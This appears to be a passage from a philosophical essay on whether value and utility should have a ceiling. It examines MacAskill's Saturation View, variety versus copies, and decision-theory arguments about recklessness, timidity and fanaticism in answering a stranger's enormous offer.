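Here Rᵢ is the reach of the experience, which may be greater for better experiences, and κ falls from 1 when the distance is zero to 0 at the edge of that reach. A saturation function φ converts intensity into brightness. It starts at 0 and rises ever more slowly towards 1. Finally, each point has a cap C(s), the most value it could contribute if fully lit, and the value of the world is

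V = ∫ C(s) × φ(I(s)) dμ(s),

where μ measures the size of each region of the landscape. By default, MacAskill subtracts a matching integral for bad experiences. Since φ never exceeds 1, V never exceeds the integral of C, which the theory requires to be finite. This is the ceiling, Vmax.

The formula includes wellbeing in the intensity before applying the saturation function φ, so the ceiling limits the value of every kind of reward the stranger might offer. More copies of Alice, more years, or a single copy with an unimaginable amount of happiness would all raise the intensity at certain points.

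MacAskill leans towards counting experiences, or similar events such as satisfied preferences, instead of whole lives. If the theory counted lives, it would imply that we should help people with very unusual lives before people with ordinary ones, even when the ordinary people were worse off and would gain more.

### Nine types of life

The draft illustrates the idea with a three-by-three grid in which each cell is a type, which we can treat for simplicity as a type of life. The middle cell is for lives that are barely good or barely bad, and the other eight are for lives with more at stake. A life in one of those eight cells spreads its wellbeing equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. That makes four cells for a life in a corner and six for a life in the middle of an edge. The brightness of a cell with intensity x is x/(x + 1).

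Suppose there are two red lives, with wellbeing 3 and 5, and one purple life with wellbeing 6. Red is in a corner, so its total wellbeing of 8 adds 2 to the intensity of each of four cells. Purple is in the edge cell next to it, so its wellbeing of 6 adds 1 to the intensity of each of six cells. The four cells that both colours reach have an intensity of 3 and a brightness of 0.75. The two that only purple reaches have an intensity of 1 and a brightness of 0.5. The value of this world is 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.

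Suppose the stranger makes N copies of someone whose life belongs to the top edge cell and has a wellbeing of 6. Each copy adds 1 to the intensity of six cells, so together the copies have a value of 6N/(N + 1).

| World | Value |
|---|---|
| One copy | 3 |
| Two copies | 4 |
| Eight copies | 5.33 |
| 3^^^^3 copies | just under 6 |
| Eight lives, one of each outer type | 7.45 |
| 8,000 lives, 1,000 of each outer type | 8.998 |

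Every life in the table has the same wellbeing. No number of copies can light the bottom row, so their total value stays below 6, while a varied world can get as close to 9 as you like. If the stranger had already made his 3^^^^3 copies, a single life from the bottom edge would raise the three dark cells to a brightness of 0.5 each, adding 1.5, which is more than all the copies after the third add combined.

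The formula for copies is exactly three times the low ceiling, so in the nine-cell world, as the LessWrong commenter claimed, 3^^^^3 copies have less than double the value of two copies. But MacAskill chose x/(x + 1) because it gives clean numbers, and he does not think real copies lose value so quickly.

*Eigenism* (2026) comes closer to the commenter's view by a different method. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to divide the credit for information that several people hold. When M newcomers join N people who already hold it, the newcomers' share is M/(N + M), which never exceeds 1. If only you hold it and M copies of you arrive, their share is M/(M + 1), or half the low ceiling.

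### Why variety might be valuable

The main argument for the Saturation View compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two lives are alike, though some lives are slightly better than others. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives that person's life. MacAskill thinks Variety is better and expects most people to agree.

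If only levels of wellbeing matter, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that Homogeneity is better than Variety. Suppose we raise everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off person, while leaving their lives as different as before. This helps nearly everyone and harms nobody, so it should be an improvement. The improved world has the same levels of wellbeing as Homogeneity, so if only those levels matter, the two are equally good, and Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety. To avoid this conclusion, a theory must count something besides levels of wellbeing.

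Forethought's draft also describes a wonderful moment, such as falling in love or having a flash of insight, for which you would give up years of ordinary happy life. Another moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources to produce, so the world consists of repetitions of the better one, and nobody ever has the first. MacAskill feels this is a tremendous loss.

Another argument for valuing variety starts from a single life. MacAskill thinks that most people, if they could live for an extraordinarily long time, would choose many different wonderful experiences over repeating their best possible one for ever, even if they could be sure of never getting bored. Some utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one you would choose if you had to live through everybody's life in turn. If they are right, and variety is worth having within one life, it should also be worth having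 across lives.

Many good things seem to matter most the first time. Michelangelo's *David* has more value than any replica, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. MacAskill suggests that lives and experiences may be like this too.

The examples are less helpful for lock-step copies. A replica of the *David* is worth less partly because its maker had Michelangelo's work to copy. If two sculptors who had never heard of each other carved the same statue, it would be odd to call one of them less accomplished. Each of the stranger's copies would likewise carve its statue or reach its pole without help from the others. Its achievement would be no smaller, though we might still think the world gains less from a second statue.

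### How the view answers the offer

Suppose you can have some good outcome B for certain, or a chance p of an outcome C and otherwise nothing. C can't be worth more than Vmax, so the gamble has an expected value of at most p × Vmax. If

p < V(B)/Vmax,

this is less than V(B), and the sure good is better, whatever C may be. In the nine-cell world, where Vmax is 9 and a single life from an edge cell has a value of 3, that life for certain is better than a one-in-three chance of anything at all.

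The same reasoning applies to the stranger, with B as whatever you would give up by kneeling. MacAskill says there is a principled place to stop in a series of trades like the devil's deals, which is when the extra wellbeing could only come from more of what the world already has in abundance.

How soon that happens depends on the saturation function, and MacAskill and the commenter disagree about it. In a follow-up about two weeks after the Forethought draft, MacAskill wrote that an exact copy adds "almost as much additional value as the first life", and that two blissful clones are a lot better than one. The high ceiling's figure of 10^36 comes from the draft, where it concerns replicas of a single type. With that ceiling, two copies fall short of double the value of one by about one part in 10^36, and 3^^^^3 copies have about 5 × 10^35 times the value of two. The commenter put 3^^^^3 copies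 at less than double the value of two.

MacAskill also mentions a saturation function that stays nearly straight for longer, x/(1 + x^k)^(1/k). When k is 10 and x is a half, it differs from a straight line by only about one part in 10,000, whereas x/(x + 1) is already a third below it. The total view would then be an excellent approximation in ordinary cases, much as Newton's physics is at ordinary speeds. But a theory this close to the total view also matches it on many long shots, which is why the high ceiling gives so little protection from the stranger.

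The limit for the whole landscape is higher still. MacAskill guesses that a world near the ceiling would need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. If we take both of his rough figures literally and suppose that each form has its own limit of 10^36 lives, Vmax is 10^24 × 10^36 = 10^60 lives. You would then kneel to a stranger who offered to fill the whole landscape if your credence that they could do it was above 10^-66. You would therefore kneel at a credence of 2^-140, which was low enough for you to refuse under the high ceiling alone. You would still refuse at one in a googol.

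It is doubtful whether he could fill it with copies of you. If Unification were true, hanging a different picture on each copy's wall would be enough to make the copies count separately. On the Saturation View, such a small change barely moves an experience across the landscape, so the varied copies add almost no more value than identical ones would. MacAskill tried basing his theory on Unification but gave up the idea because the best future would then consist of nearly identical lives that differed only in trivial details.

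To escape the limit, the stranger would have to give the copies very different experiences, and they might eventually stop being copies of you. MacAskill speculates that your life might brighten only the lives that are psychologically continuous with yours in Parfit's sense, without his requirement about causes. All copies of you would then share the same limited part of the landscape, however the stranger varied them. He could avoid this by offering other people instead, but that would be a different offer.

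### Better for nobody

Elliott Thornley finds it obvious that Homogeneity is better than Variety. In a comment in Forethought's newsletter, he points out that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's life better. You could tell the people who lose that the universe is now more varied, but none of them benefits from that. Thornley cites Bostrom's remark that what matters about a utopia is how good it is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

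MacAskill replies that the value of variety lies in the pattern of good things in the world and was never supposed to be a benefit to anyone. If we reject all value of this kind, we must also deny that nature, art or knowledge has any value beyond what it does for people, but many people would happily deny that.

His other reply returns to the comparison with a single life. Someone who chooses many different experiences over endless repetition of the best one also makes some moments worse than they could have been. But we wouldn't seriously object that their Tuesday should have been as good as their Monday, because the life as a whole is richer. If the boundaries between people don't matter morally, the same could be true of the world.

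The comparison with variety within a life is weakest for copies in separate simulations, the case that matters most for the offer. A person who has had a varied life can remember it, look forward to the next part and be glad of the whole, while the copies know nothing of one another. One LessWrong reader, responding to Forethought's follow-up, set memory aside by imagining a choice between an amazing experience and a slightly less amazing one, with no memory of having had either before. The reader would pick the better one. If we share that preference, our wish for variety within a life may largely be a wish to remember a varied life, and it gives us little reason to want variety among strangers.

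Thornley's objection applies less directly to the offer than to the choice between the two worlds, because the stranger isn't proposing to make anyone worse off for the sake of variety. But an agent who refuses him because of the ceiling must still accept that the happiness of the copies who never come to exist would have added too little to the world to justify a few minutes of kneeling.

### Whether the last copy's happiness counts for less

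The LessWrong reader also objected that an experience is good whatever else exists. If someone told you that your wonderful evening didn't count because a clone had one just like it last week, you would answer that you felt it, it was good, and "you can't take that away from me". A newsletter reader who has an identical twin asked, playing devil's advocate, whether he now had less moral worth than other people.

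With a limit of 10^36 lives, one near-duplicate makes no measurable difference to the value that the twin's life adds. The view discounts only what the evening adds to the world, and doesn't imply that the evening was any less good for the person who had it.

But with enough copies, the gap between the two becomes extreme. Suppose 10^40 copies already exist and the ceiling for their type is the high one. The next copy adds about 10^-8 times as much value as the first did, so thirty good years of its life add as much as nine or ten seconds of the first copy's. Yet those years are just as vivid and long for the person living them. In the EA Forum discussion of Forethought's draft, Tobias Häberli found it very hard to accept that an extremely deep and happy life could add almost nothing because of people it never affects.

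Another reader of the newsletter pressed the point with an example. If the world is already full of a certain kind of bliss, and nobody has ever tasted anything like an M&M, then on the Saturation View it may be better to give one person an M&M than to turn any number of miserable lives into lives of that bliss.

MacAskill can reply that such cases need astronomical numbers of near-copies, and that our intuitions about them may be unreliable. Häberli seems right to answer this kind of reply by pointing out that the repugnant conclusion also needs enormous numbers, and that MacAskill relies on our intuitions about it when he argues against the total view. 3^^^^3 copies are also far more than the M&M example requires, so anyone who uses the Saturation View to refuse the stranger can't dismiss the view's results for vast numbers as irrelevant.

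### Whether variety is merely useful

A world of copies sounds dull, lonely and fragile. A varied society can generate more ideas and adapt to more dangers. If we are unsure what is valuable, making many different things also improves our chances of making something valuable. These are all reasons to want variety for its effects, and the total view can accept them.

Paolo Lammens argued in the EA Forum discussion that Homogeneity seems worse only because we imagine being bored in it. But the example stipulates that everyone there is at least as well off as anyone in Variety, so their level of wellbeing already reflects any boredom. Marking the world down again for lack of variety counts the same loss twice. A critic in the newsletter thought the example barely made sense. Everyone in Homogeneity lives the life of the best-off person in Variety, including that person's friendships, but the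 friends don't exist. Either the friendships are illusions, which on many theories makes the lives much worse, or the people live among their own duplicates and probably have much less interesting lives.

Another commenter, JKM, looked for a case without such distractions and imagined a polar bear taking a route that no polar bear has ever taken. The route feels to the bear exactly as any other would. JKM doesn't care that something new has happened, and few people would.

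MacAskill concedes that variety is often useful, but he still finds Homogeneity worse when he sets that usefulness aside. It's unclear how much this should persuade anyone else. People can't easily imagine a pleasure that never gets boring, since none of us has had one, so the intuition that variety matters may well persist even when variety is no longer useful. The polar bear example doesn't settle the matter either, because on the Saturation View a new route adds nothing unless it provides a noticeably different experience.

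The intuition also seems to depend on what we copy. Another reader of the newsletter describes Life A, which contains friendship, love, sport, scholarship, art and every other major good. Copying it endlessly would leave out some narrower lives, such as that of a painter who lives like a monk, but it isn't obvious that this would be a great loss. The stranger promises to satisfy each copy's considered wishes completely, so the copies' lives would presumably be more like Life A than like one moment of bliss on a loop. If the theory counts experiences, the ceiling on the value of such lives would also be higher, because they include many kinds of experience.

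### Why a ceiling and not a logarithm

Even if variety matters for its own sake, value need not have a ceiling. The reader who asked why MacAskill had not used a logarithm added that any limit on brightness must be in the eye, not the landscape. On this view, one more happy person would always add value from the point of view of the universe, no matter how many similar minds already existed.

MacAskill motivates the ceiling by the limited amount of terrain to light, but a finite terrain limits total value only if each part of it can hold only a finite amount. If the brightness of each of the nine cells were log2(x + 1), the value of the copies would rise without limit, even though they would still light only six cells. The world would still benefit from variety, but a stranger could still make his offer tempting by adding enough arrows to the number of copies he promises.

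Whether copies can ever make up for a lack of variety depends on the function. With x/(x + 1), eight lives of different types have a value of 7.45, which no number of copies can match. With the logarithm, the same eight lives have a value of about 23.37, and fourteen copies from the top edge are slightly better. MacAskill appeals to the intuition that some varied and flourishing world is better than any number of replicas of one life, however good that life is. Someone who shares this intuition has a reason to prefer a function with a ceiling, but merely thinking that variety is good doesn't provide one.

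The height of the ceiling is harder to defend, because we have no way to determine, independently of the theory, how large the landscape is or how far an experience reaches across it. MacAskill says that, for now, we should treat types and distances as mathematical structures that produce the results we want. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* praises his candour but objects that he has fitted the landscape to the intuitions of the people defining it.

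An example is how the theory avoids the repugnant conclusion. It assumes that barely good experiences can light only a small part of the landscape, like the single middle cell of the grid. Lammens called this an ad hoc patch, since barely good lives might be more varied than excellent ones. MacAskill answers that some experiences, such as creative insight, are never barely good, while he can think of few that are always barely good. This is plausible for single experiences, but a life can mix great joys with almost equally great sorrows, and he accepts that enough such lives could be better than a utopia.

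The same freedom affects how good the stranger's odds must be. If 10^36 is only a guess at how many copies it takes to get halfway to the limit, 10^20 or 10^50 would fit MacAskill's arguments for variety just as well. Kneeling is worthwhile only at odds better than 10^-26 if the figure is 10^20, but at any odds better than 10^-56 if it is 10^50.

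## Arguments for and against a ceiling on utility

An agent's utility can have a ceiling even if the value of copies has none, because utility also reflects the agent's attitude to risk. Most arguments for and against such a ceiling come from decision theory, and they apply to whatever the stranger promises, whether copies, years of life or lives saved.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking gambles is reckless, timid or intransitive. A reckless theory prefers any chance, however tiny, of some large enough payoff to any sure good. A timid theory holds that, for any limit on the drop in probability, however small, there is some payoff and some drop within that limit that no increase in the payoff could make up for. An intransitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

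A transitive theory that is not timid must be reckless. If a larger payoff can always make up for losing a thousandth of the chance, the devil can always name a payoff that makes the next exchange an improvement. After about 27,600 exchanges, the chance of getting anything is down to one in a trillion, yet the theory must still rank this last ticket above the certain year of life. With more exchanges, the devil could bring the chance as close to zero as he likes.

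Expected utility theory requires transitive preferences, so an agent that follows it must be reckless or timid, and a ceiling makes it timid. If the ceiling is 1, the agent prefers a certain payoff with a utility of 0.9995 to a 0.999 chance of anything, because the gamble's expected utility can't exceed 0.999. For payoffs closer to the ceiling, even smaller drops in probability are enough to make the gamble worse. With the high ceiling, where K is 10^36, an agent becomes this cautious at about 2 × 10^39 copies.

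Changing how the agent treats probabilities doesn't remove the need for a ceiling. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a cautious agent shrinks the probability of a good outcome before multiplying it by the utility. If the agent squares probabilities, one chance in a million counts as one in a trillion. But the stranger can offset this by promising a million times as much utility.

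Few people want to avoid the problem by giving up transitivity. An agent with intransitive preferences may pay to end up where it started, like someone who accepts all of Omega's trades in the Lifespan Dilemma and then pays to undo them. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to reject transitivity, though they think their results could reasonably make someone more confident in rejecting it.

### A ticket better than any prize it can pay

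Suppose the stranger offers a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble that pays 2^n copies if heads first comes up on toss n. An agent that values every copy equally prefers this ticket to any finite number of guaranteed copies. But the ticket always pays a finite number, so whatever the agent wins, it would trade its winnings for another identical ticket.

This conflicts with a principle that Beckstead and Thomas call prospect-outcome dominance, under which gamble A should be better than gamble B if A is better than every possible outcome of B. If A and B are two separate St Petersburg tickets, the agent prefers A to every possible outcome of B but has no reason to prefer A to B itself.

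A similar problem arises for every reckless theory, including those that reject expected utility. For any payoff x₀, recklessness implies that there is some x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain. There is also some x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. Suppose a single gamble pays x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8, and so on. Its chance of paying x₂ is enough to make it better than x₁ for certain, its chance of paying x₃ is enough to make it better than x₂ for certain, and so on, so the gamble is better than any prize it could pay.

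The last step assumes that adding the other prizes doesn't make the gamble worse. This follows from outcome-outcome dominance, the principle that a gamble is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. A reckless theory therefore has to reject one of the two dominance principles. Beckstead and Thomas consider this a serious objection to recklessness.

An agent whose utility has a ceiling avoids the problem. With the low ceiling, the ticket has an expected utility of about 1.53, slightly more than the utility of three certain copies. If the ticket yielded two copies, this agent would swap them for a new ticket, but it would keep four or more.

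Reckless agents also find it hard to resist offers of infinite payoffs. If a one-in-a-googol chance of enough finite copies is better than a happy life, the same chance of infinitely many copies must be at least as good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that is almost certain that infinite payoffs are impossible. It can spend its resources on building a utopia or on searching for an infinite payoff. A reckless civilisation would probably keep searching even as it grew more certain of failure, and never build the utopia.

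### Sure losses

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes how someone could exploit an agent that prefers a St Petersburg ticket to any finite prize. The agent starts with an improved ticket that always yields one more happy life than an ordinary one. After the draw, it will be able to exchange its winnings and $100 for an ordinary ticket, and it knows it will accept no matter what it has won. But before the draw, it can pay $50 to rule out the exchange. It pays, because otherwise it would end up with a worse ticket and $100 less. It could have kept the improved ticket without paying anything by refusing both deals.

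Someone could also offer the agent a series of bets on which toss is the first to land heads. On bet 1, the agent loses 1 unit of utility if it is toss 1 and wins 3 if it is toss 2. On bet 2, the agent loses 4 if it is toss 2 and wins 9 if it is toss 3. On bet 3, the agent loses 10 if it is toss 3 and wins 21 if it is toss 4, and so on. Every bet has a positive expected utility, which for bet 1 is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. But an agent that accepts them all loses exactly 1 unit whichever toss is the first to land heads. If it is toss 3, for instance, the agent wins 9 on bet 2 and loses 10 on bet 3.

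If utility has a ceiling, nobody can offer the whole series, because the prizes would soon have to exceed it. A defender of unlimited utility can reply that the agent is certain to lose only by accepting infinitely many bets, and that infinite series of choices create problems for many sensible theories. This reply is fair for the series of bets, but Kosonen's case involves only two decisions. That case requires a ticket with infinitely many possible prizes, though, so someone who thinks such tickets are impossible could dismiss it too.

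The same assumption matters for von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions. One of them, continuity, implies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a small enough chance of A, with C otherwise, is worse than B. Suppose A is a St Petersburg ticket, B is a thousand copies and C is none. Without a ceiling, any chance of the ticket, however small, has infinite expected utility and is better than the thousand copies, which violates continuity. Kosonen concludes that the standard conditions require a ceiling once we allow gambles with infinitely many outcomes, though they don't require one for gambles with finitely many.

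It is also hard to defend an unlimited utility function by appealing to the long run. People often recommend maximising expected utility because it will very probably do best over many choices. Kosonen tells a story in which Satan offers Pascal a toss of a heavily biased coin. If it lands heads, Satan will create an enormous number of happy planets, and if it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer terribly for fifty years. Satan repeats the offer every fifty years, 20 million times in all. The chance that the coin will ever land heads is one in Graham's number, which is far larger than 3^^^^3. Pascal accepts each time because the promised planets more than make up for the odds. Even over this many choices, maximising expected utility almost certainly leads to disaster, with humanity suffering for a billion years.

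### Aumann's argument

An agent whose utility has no ceiling would give up a happy life for a tiny chance of a good enough prize. Lehmann writes in *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* that the economist Robert Aumann found this very unreasonable and concluded that utility should have a ceiling.

Most people would probably agree, at least about their own lives. The argument is less convincing when the prize goes to others, since people admire those who risk their lives on a slim hope of saving a crowd. It also doesn't establish how high the ceiling is. You could refuse to stake your life at odds of one in a googol and still have a ceiling of 10^36 times the utility of that life. With a ceiling that high, you would still kneel to a stranger for a one in 10^40 chance at a large enough prize.

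Lehmann points out that Aumann's argument leaves room for infinite utilities. Suppose nothing is better than a long and happy life, and its utility is infinite. Then no prize could tempt you to gamble it away. But a patient with only weeks to live would accept surgery with any chance of giving them such a life, however small, even if they would otherwise die during the operation. Lehmann thinks we shouldn't dismiss this preference as irrational. The patient is reckless about small chances of one particular prize, but the stranger can't exploit this by adding more arrows.

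### De Blanc's theorem

An agent with unlimited utility may be in trouble even if no stranger approaches it. The agent must consider every possible way the world might turn out, and some of the possibilities may contain so much utility that the expected total has no finite value. This is the problem that de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, examined. In his model, an agent acts, perceives the result, acts again and so on forever, without knowing what kind of environment it is in. He makes four main assumptions:

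1. The agent gives a probability above zero to every environment that a computer program could simulate.
2. A program can calculate, from the description of any such environment, some number above zero that the environment's probability is certain not to fall below.
3. The agent's utility depends only on its perceptions.
4. For any level of utility, a program can find a finite series of perceptions that guarantees at least that much.

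The first two assumptions hold for a universal prior, which considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. De Blanc proved that the expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, in the same computable sense, expected utility is always undefined. The agent cannot use expected utility to choose between kneeling and refusing, or between any other options.

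The proof uses programs that print a number and stop. If we list all possible programs, the largest number that any of the first n can print exceeds every computable function of n infinitely often. For each of these numbers, there is an environment that gives the agent at least that much utility. Its description only has to include the program that prints the number, so its probability stays above some positive computable function of n. For infinitely many environments, probability times utility is therefore at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

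Gathering evidence doesn't help. Each of these environments matches everything the agent has perceived so far, so the evidence never makes it less probable.

De Blanc suggests that the simplest solution may be a utility function with a ceiling and a floor. He also mentions that the agent might ignore some computable environments or have a utility function that no program can calculate. He admits that the third assumption is questionable, because it is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families instead of their families. An agent that wants the stranger's copies to exist cares about something it will never perceive, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. De Blanc thinks it may be possible to extend the proof to some such agents.

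The second assumption rules out penalties that reduce an environment's probability at least in proportion to the utility it contains, much as Hanson's proposal reduces it in proportion to the number of people affected. Under such a penalty, no program could calculate the lower limits that de Blanc needs, because it would have to determine in advance how large a number another program would print. So the theorem supports a ceiling only if we have already rejected penalties of this kind.

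A related problem arises without a universal prior. In the Pasadena game, a coin again decides the payoff, but the payoffs alternate between good and bad. Multiplying each by its probability gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. We can get any total by adding these terms in a different order, so the game has no expected value. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the value of humanity's future plausibly has a distribution with a similar problem. If it does, and we add up the value of every life and rank acts by expected value alone, no real option is better than any other. A suitable utility function that isn't proportional to value could solve this, but Wilkinson prefers to strengthen expected value theory so that it can compare such options.

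### The raffle

The arguments against a ceiling mostly describe choices in which timidity looks absurd. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a gamble, P, with a 10 per cent chance of drawing a golden ticket, which sets off a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. A redesigned mechanism saves 10,000 lives but fails 1 per cent of the time, and when it fails it still saves 999. This gamble, P1, seems much better than P. In P2, the mechanism saves 100,000 lives when it works and 998 when it fails. Each further redesign multiplies the number saved when the mechanism works by ten and reduces the number saved when it fails by one.

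If each gamble is better than the one before, P1000 must be better than P. P1000 offers a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. But a timid agent may rank P at least as high as a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number of lives. Such an agent must reject at least one of the redesigns.

We can find out which one for an agent that gives N saved lives a utility of N/(N + 10).

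| Gamble | Lives saved if the mechanism works | Lives saved if it fails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.09901 |
| P1 | 10,000 | 999 | 0.09989 |
| P5 | 10^8 | 995 | 0.09999 |
| P999 | 10^1002 | 1 | 0.09909 |
| P1000 | 10^1003 | 0 | 0.09900 |

The agent accepts the first five redesigns and rejects the rest. At P5 its utility is almost at the ceiling if the mechanism works, so saving ten times as many people can't make up for losing one more in a failure, even though only one raffle in a thousand fails. Even so, every gamble up to P999 is better than P, and only P1000 is worse.

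This looks monstrous if the lives belong to 10^1003 strangers, but the ceiling in the example is also absurdly low. An agent with the high ceiling considers P1000 enormously better than P. P would have to save about 10^38 people before that agent became timid in the same way, and at that scale it is less obvious that we should trust our feeling that every redesign is an improvement. If the lives are lock-step copies of one person, even the table's ceiling may not seem so strange, since someone might care far more about whether one copy survives than about how many others do.

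### What exists in other galaxies

If utility has a ceiling, the value of creating another life may depend on how many lives exist in places we can't affect. Suppose a distant galaxy will contain 10^49 good lives if a certain coin lands heads, and none if it lands tails. You can choose between two machines, the first of which will create 10^61 lives here if the same coin lands heads. The second will create 10^49 lives here if the coin lands tails and another event, with a chance of about one in a trillion, also occurs. Its overall chance of creating those lives is therefore about one in two trillion.

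The first machine offers a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability, but an agent with the high ceiling prefers the second. If the coin lands heads, the distant galaxy alone brings the agent's utility so close to the ceiling that another 10^61 lives add almost nothing. Without the distant galaxy, the agent would choose the first machine. Beckstead and Thomas generalize this case to show that all timid theories have the same problem.

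They also describe a utopia whose historians are nearly certain that the past was splendid too, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a miserable one. The utopia can choose either a modest benefit for everyone alive if the past was good, or a benefit for a few people if it was miserable. If utility has a ceiling, the second option may be better, because benefits count for more in a world that has been less good overall. So an agent with a ceiling on utility can still bet on long shots.

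For some goods, this dependence on distant facts isn't strange. A conservationist deciding whether to breed a rare beetle would want to know whether a zoo on another continent already had ten thousand of them. MacAskill replies that, on the Saturation View, distant lives affect the value of creating new lives only if they are similar to those new lives, so a galaxy full of very different minds would leave the value of a human life unchanged.

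The reply works less well for the stranger's offer, because copies of the same agent are as similar as lives can be. Before kneeling, an agent who accepts the Saturation View would need to know how many near-copies of itself already exist. If the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks likely, there may be infinitely many, and the stranger could add no value by creating more. But then nobody else could add value by improving a similar life either. A defender of the ceiling would need another way to compare acts in an infinite universe.

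### When copies already exist

Suppose N copies of you already exist, and the stranger asks you to let him delete one of them as the price of his offer. If utility is N/(N + K), losing one copy reduces it by

K/((N + K − 1)(N + K)).

After the loss, the distance to the ceiling is K/(N + K − 1), and even the largest promise can't add more than that. Dividing the loss by this distance gives the break-even probability for an unlimited promise, which is exactly 1/(N + K). At the current marginal utility of a copy, the room left below the ceiling is worth N + K copies. This number grows with N, so the more copies already exist, the easier it is for the stranger to tempt you.

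The result depends on the shape of the utility curve. If utility is 1 − exp(−N/K), the last copy's contribution and the room left below the ceiling shrink by the same factor as copies accumulate, so the break-even probability is about 1/K however many copies exist. When K is 1,000, that is about 1 in 1,000.

| Copies that already exist | Break-even probability with N/(N + K) | Break-even probability with 1 − exp(−N/K) |
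|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,001 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,001,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 trillion | about 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 1,000 |

The effect reverses if the stranger asks you to kneel and the disutility of kneeling doesn't depend on the number of copies. With the high ceiling and no existing copies, you would kneel at any odds better than 10^-42. If 10^40 copies already exist, the odds must be better than 10^-38, because your utility is already closer to the ceiling and the stranger can add less to it.

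Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas proved a similar result for theories that don't simply add up wellbeing. When a large enough population is unaffected by our choices, many of these theories have nearly the same implications as additive ones. Similarly, when N is enormous, the curve N/(N + K) is almost straight over any change much smaller than N, so an agent near the ceiling values additional copies almost linearly over that range.

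The exponential curve never straightens out in this way. An agent that uses it can choose between gambles on copies without knowing how many copies exist elsewhere, as long as that number is independent of the gambles. This answers the simplest version of the objection about distant galaxies, but not the version in which the same coin decides what happens in both places. However, the exponential curve is much worse for anyone troubled by how little the last copy's happiness counts. When 100 × K copies exist, one more adds about 10^-4 times as much utility as the first did if utility is N/(N + K), but only about 4 × 10^-44 times as much if it is 1 − exp(−N/K).

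### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts recklessness about moral value, calling it "fanaticism", and argues that the alternatives are worse. To avoid fanaticism, we must turn down attractive trades and let our choices depend on remote events, such as those in ancient Egypt. We must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or become absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Often we must even refuse to rank gambles the way we already know we would if we learned more.

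Wilkinson's Indology argument concerns the last of these drawbacks. Suppose you don't think a particular long shot is better than a modest sure good, and you are very unsure how much good there was in the ancient Indus Valley. If your uncertainty is spread widely enough in the right way, adding that unknown amount to both options makes the long shot at least as likely as the sure good to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some totals. It therefore seems you should choose the long shot.

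Now suppose archaeologists discover exactly what happened. Whatever they find adds the same known amount to both options, so you would again deny that the long shot is better. You know this before they start digging. Wilkinson finds it more absurd to choose the long shot despite knowing this than to accept fanaticism.

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that this argument for fanaticism can't succeed as it stands, because its assumptions imply that fanaticism is false. One of them is that if a gamble would not be better than another whatever you learned, it is not better now. Fanaticism conflicts with this assumption. Suppose there is an ordinary St Petersburg ticket and a separate one that always pays one extra life. The improved ticket is better, since it has a higher chance of reaching some totals and never a lower one. Yet whatever the improved ticket turns out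 to have paid, a fanatic who learns the amount will prefer the ordinary ticket, whose prize is still unknown.

Russell raises a similar difficulty for the argument about distant galaxies. That argument relies on the general principle that adding the same distant prospects to two options never changes which is better. Let W be an ordinary St Petersburg ticket that pays in happy lives, and define two more tickets, X and Y, using an extra coin toss. If the extra coin lands heads, X pays one life and Y pays one life less than twice W's prize. If it lands tails, X and Y swap payoffs.

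X then has a 1/2 chance of yielding 1 life, a 1/4 chance of yielding 3, a 1/8 chance of yielding 7 and so on. W has the same chances of yielding 2, 4, 8 and so on, so W is better than X, and for the same reason it is better than Y. According to the principle, W here and W again in another galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But X and Y together always yield twice W's prize, just as the two Ws do, and one option can't be better than another if both always have the same result.

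We must therefore either accept that distant lives sometimes affect what we should do, or deny that happy lives in one place can always make up for losses in another. Russell illustrates the second possibility with separate ceilings for value near us and value far away. With such ceilings, lives in a distant galaxy don't reduce how much value we can add here. But once value in the distant region is near its ceiling, no number of happy lives there can make up for a large loss here.

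The galaxy argument might survive if we applied the principle only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Russell leaves this open, but can't see what would support the restricted principle without also supporting the general one. The argument is therefore weaker than it seems, because a theory without a ceiling may also imply that distant lives matter. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

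### Prospects that are better for no one

Kosonen's main objection applies to anyone who ranks outcomes by adding up everyone's wellbeing but chooses between gambles using a utility function with a ceiling. Suppose a world with total wellbeing W has utility W/(W + 10), and a coin toss will decide how well Alice and some other people fare.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Alice 10, others 90 in total | Alice 10, others 0 |
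| Risky | Alice 20, others 90 in total | Alice 6, others 0 |

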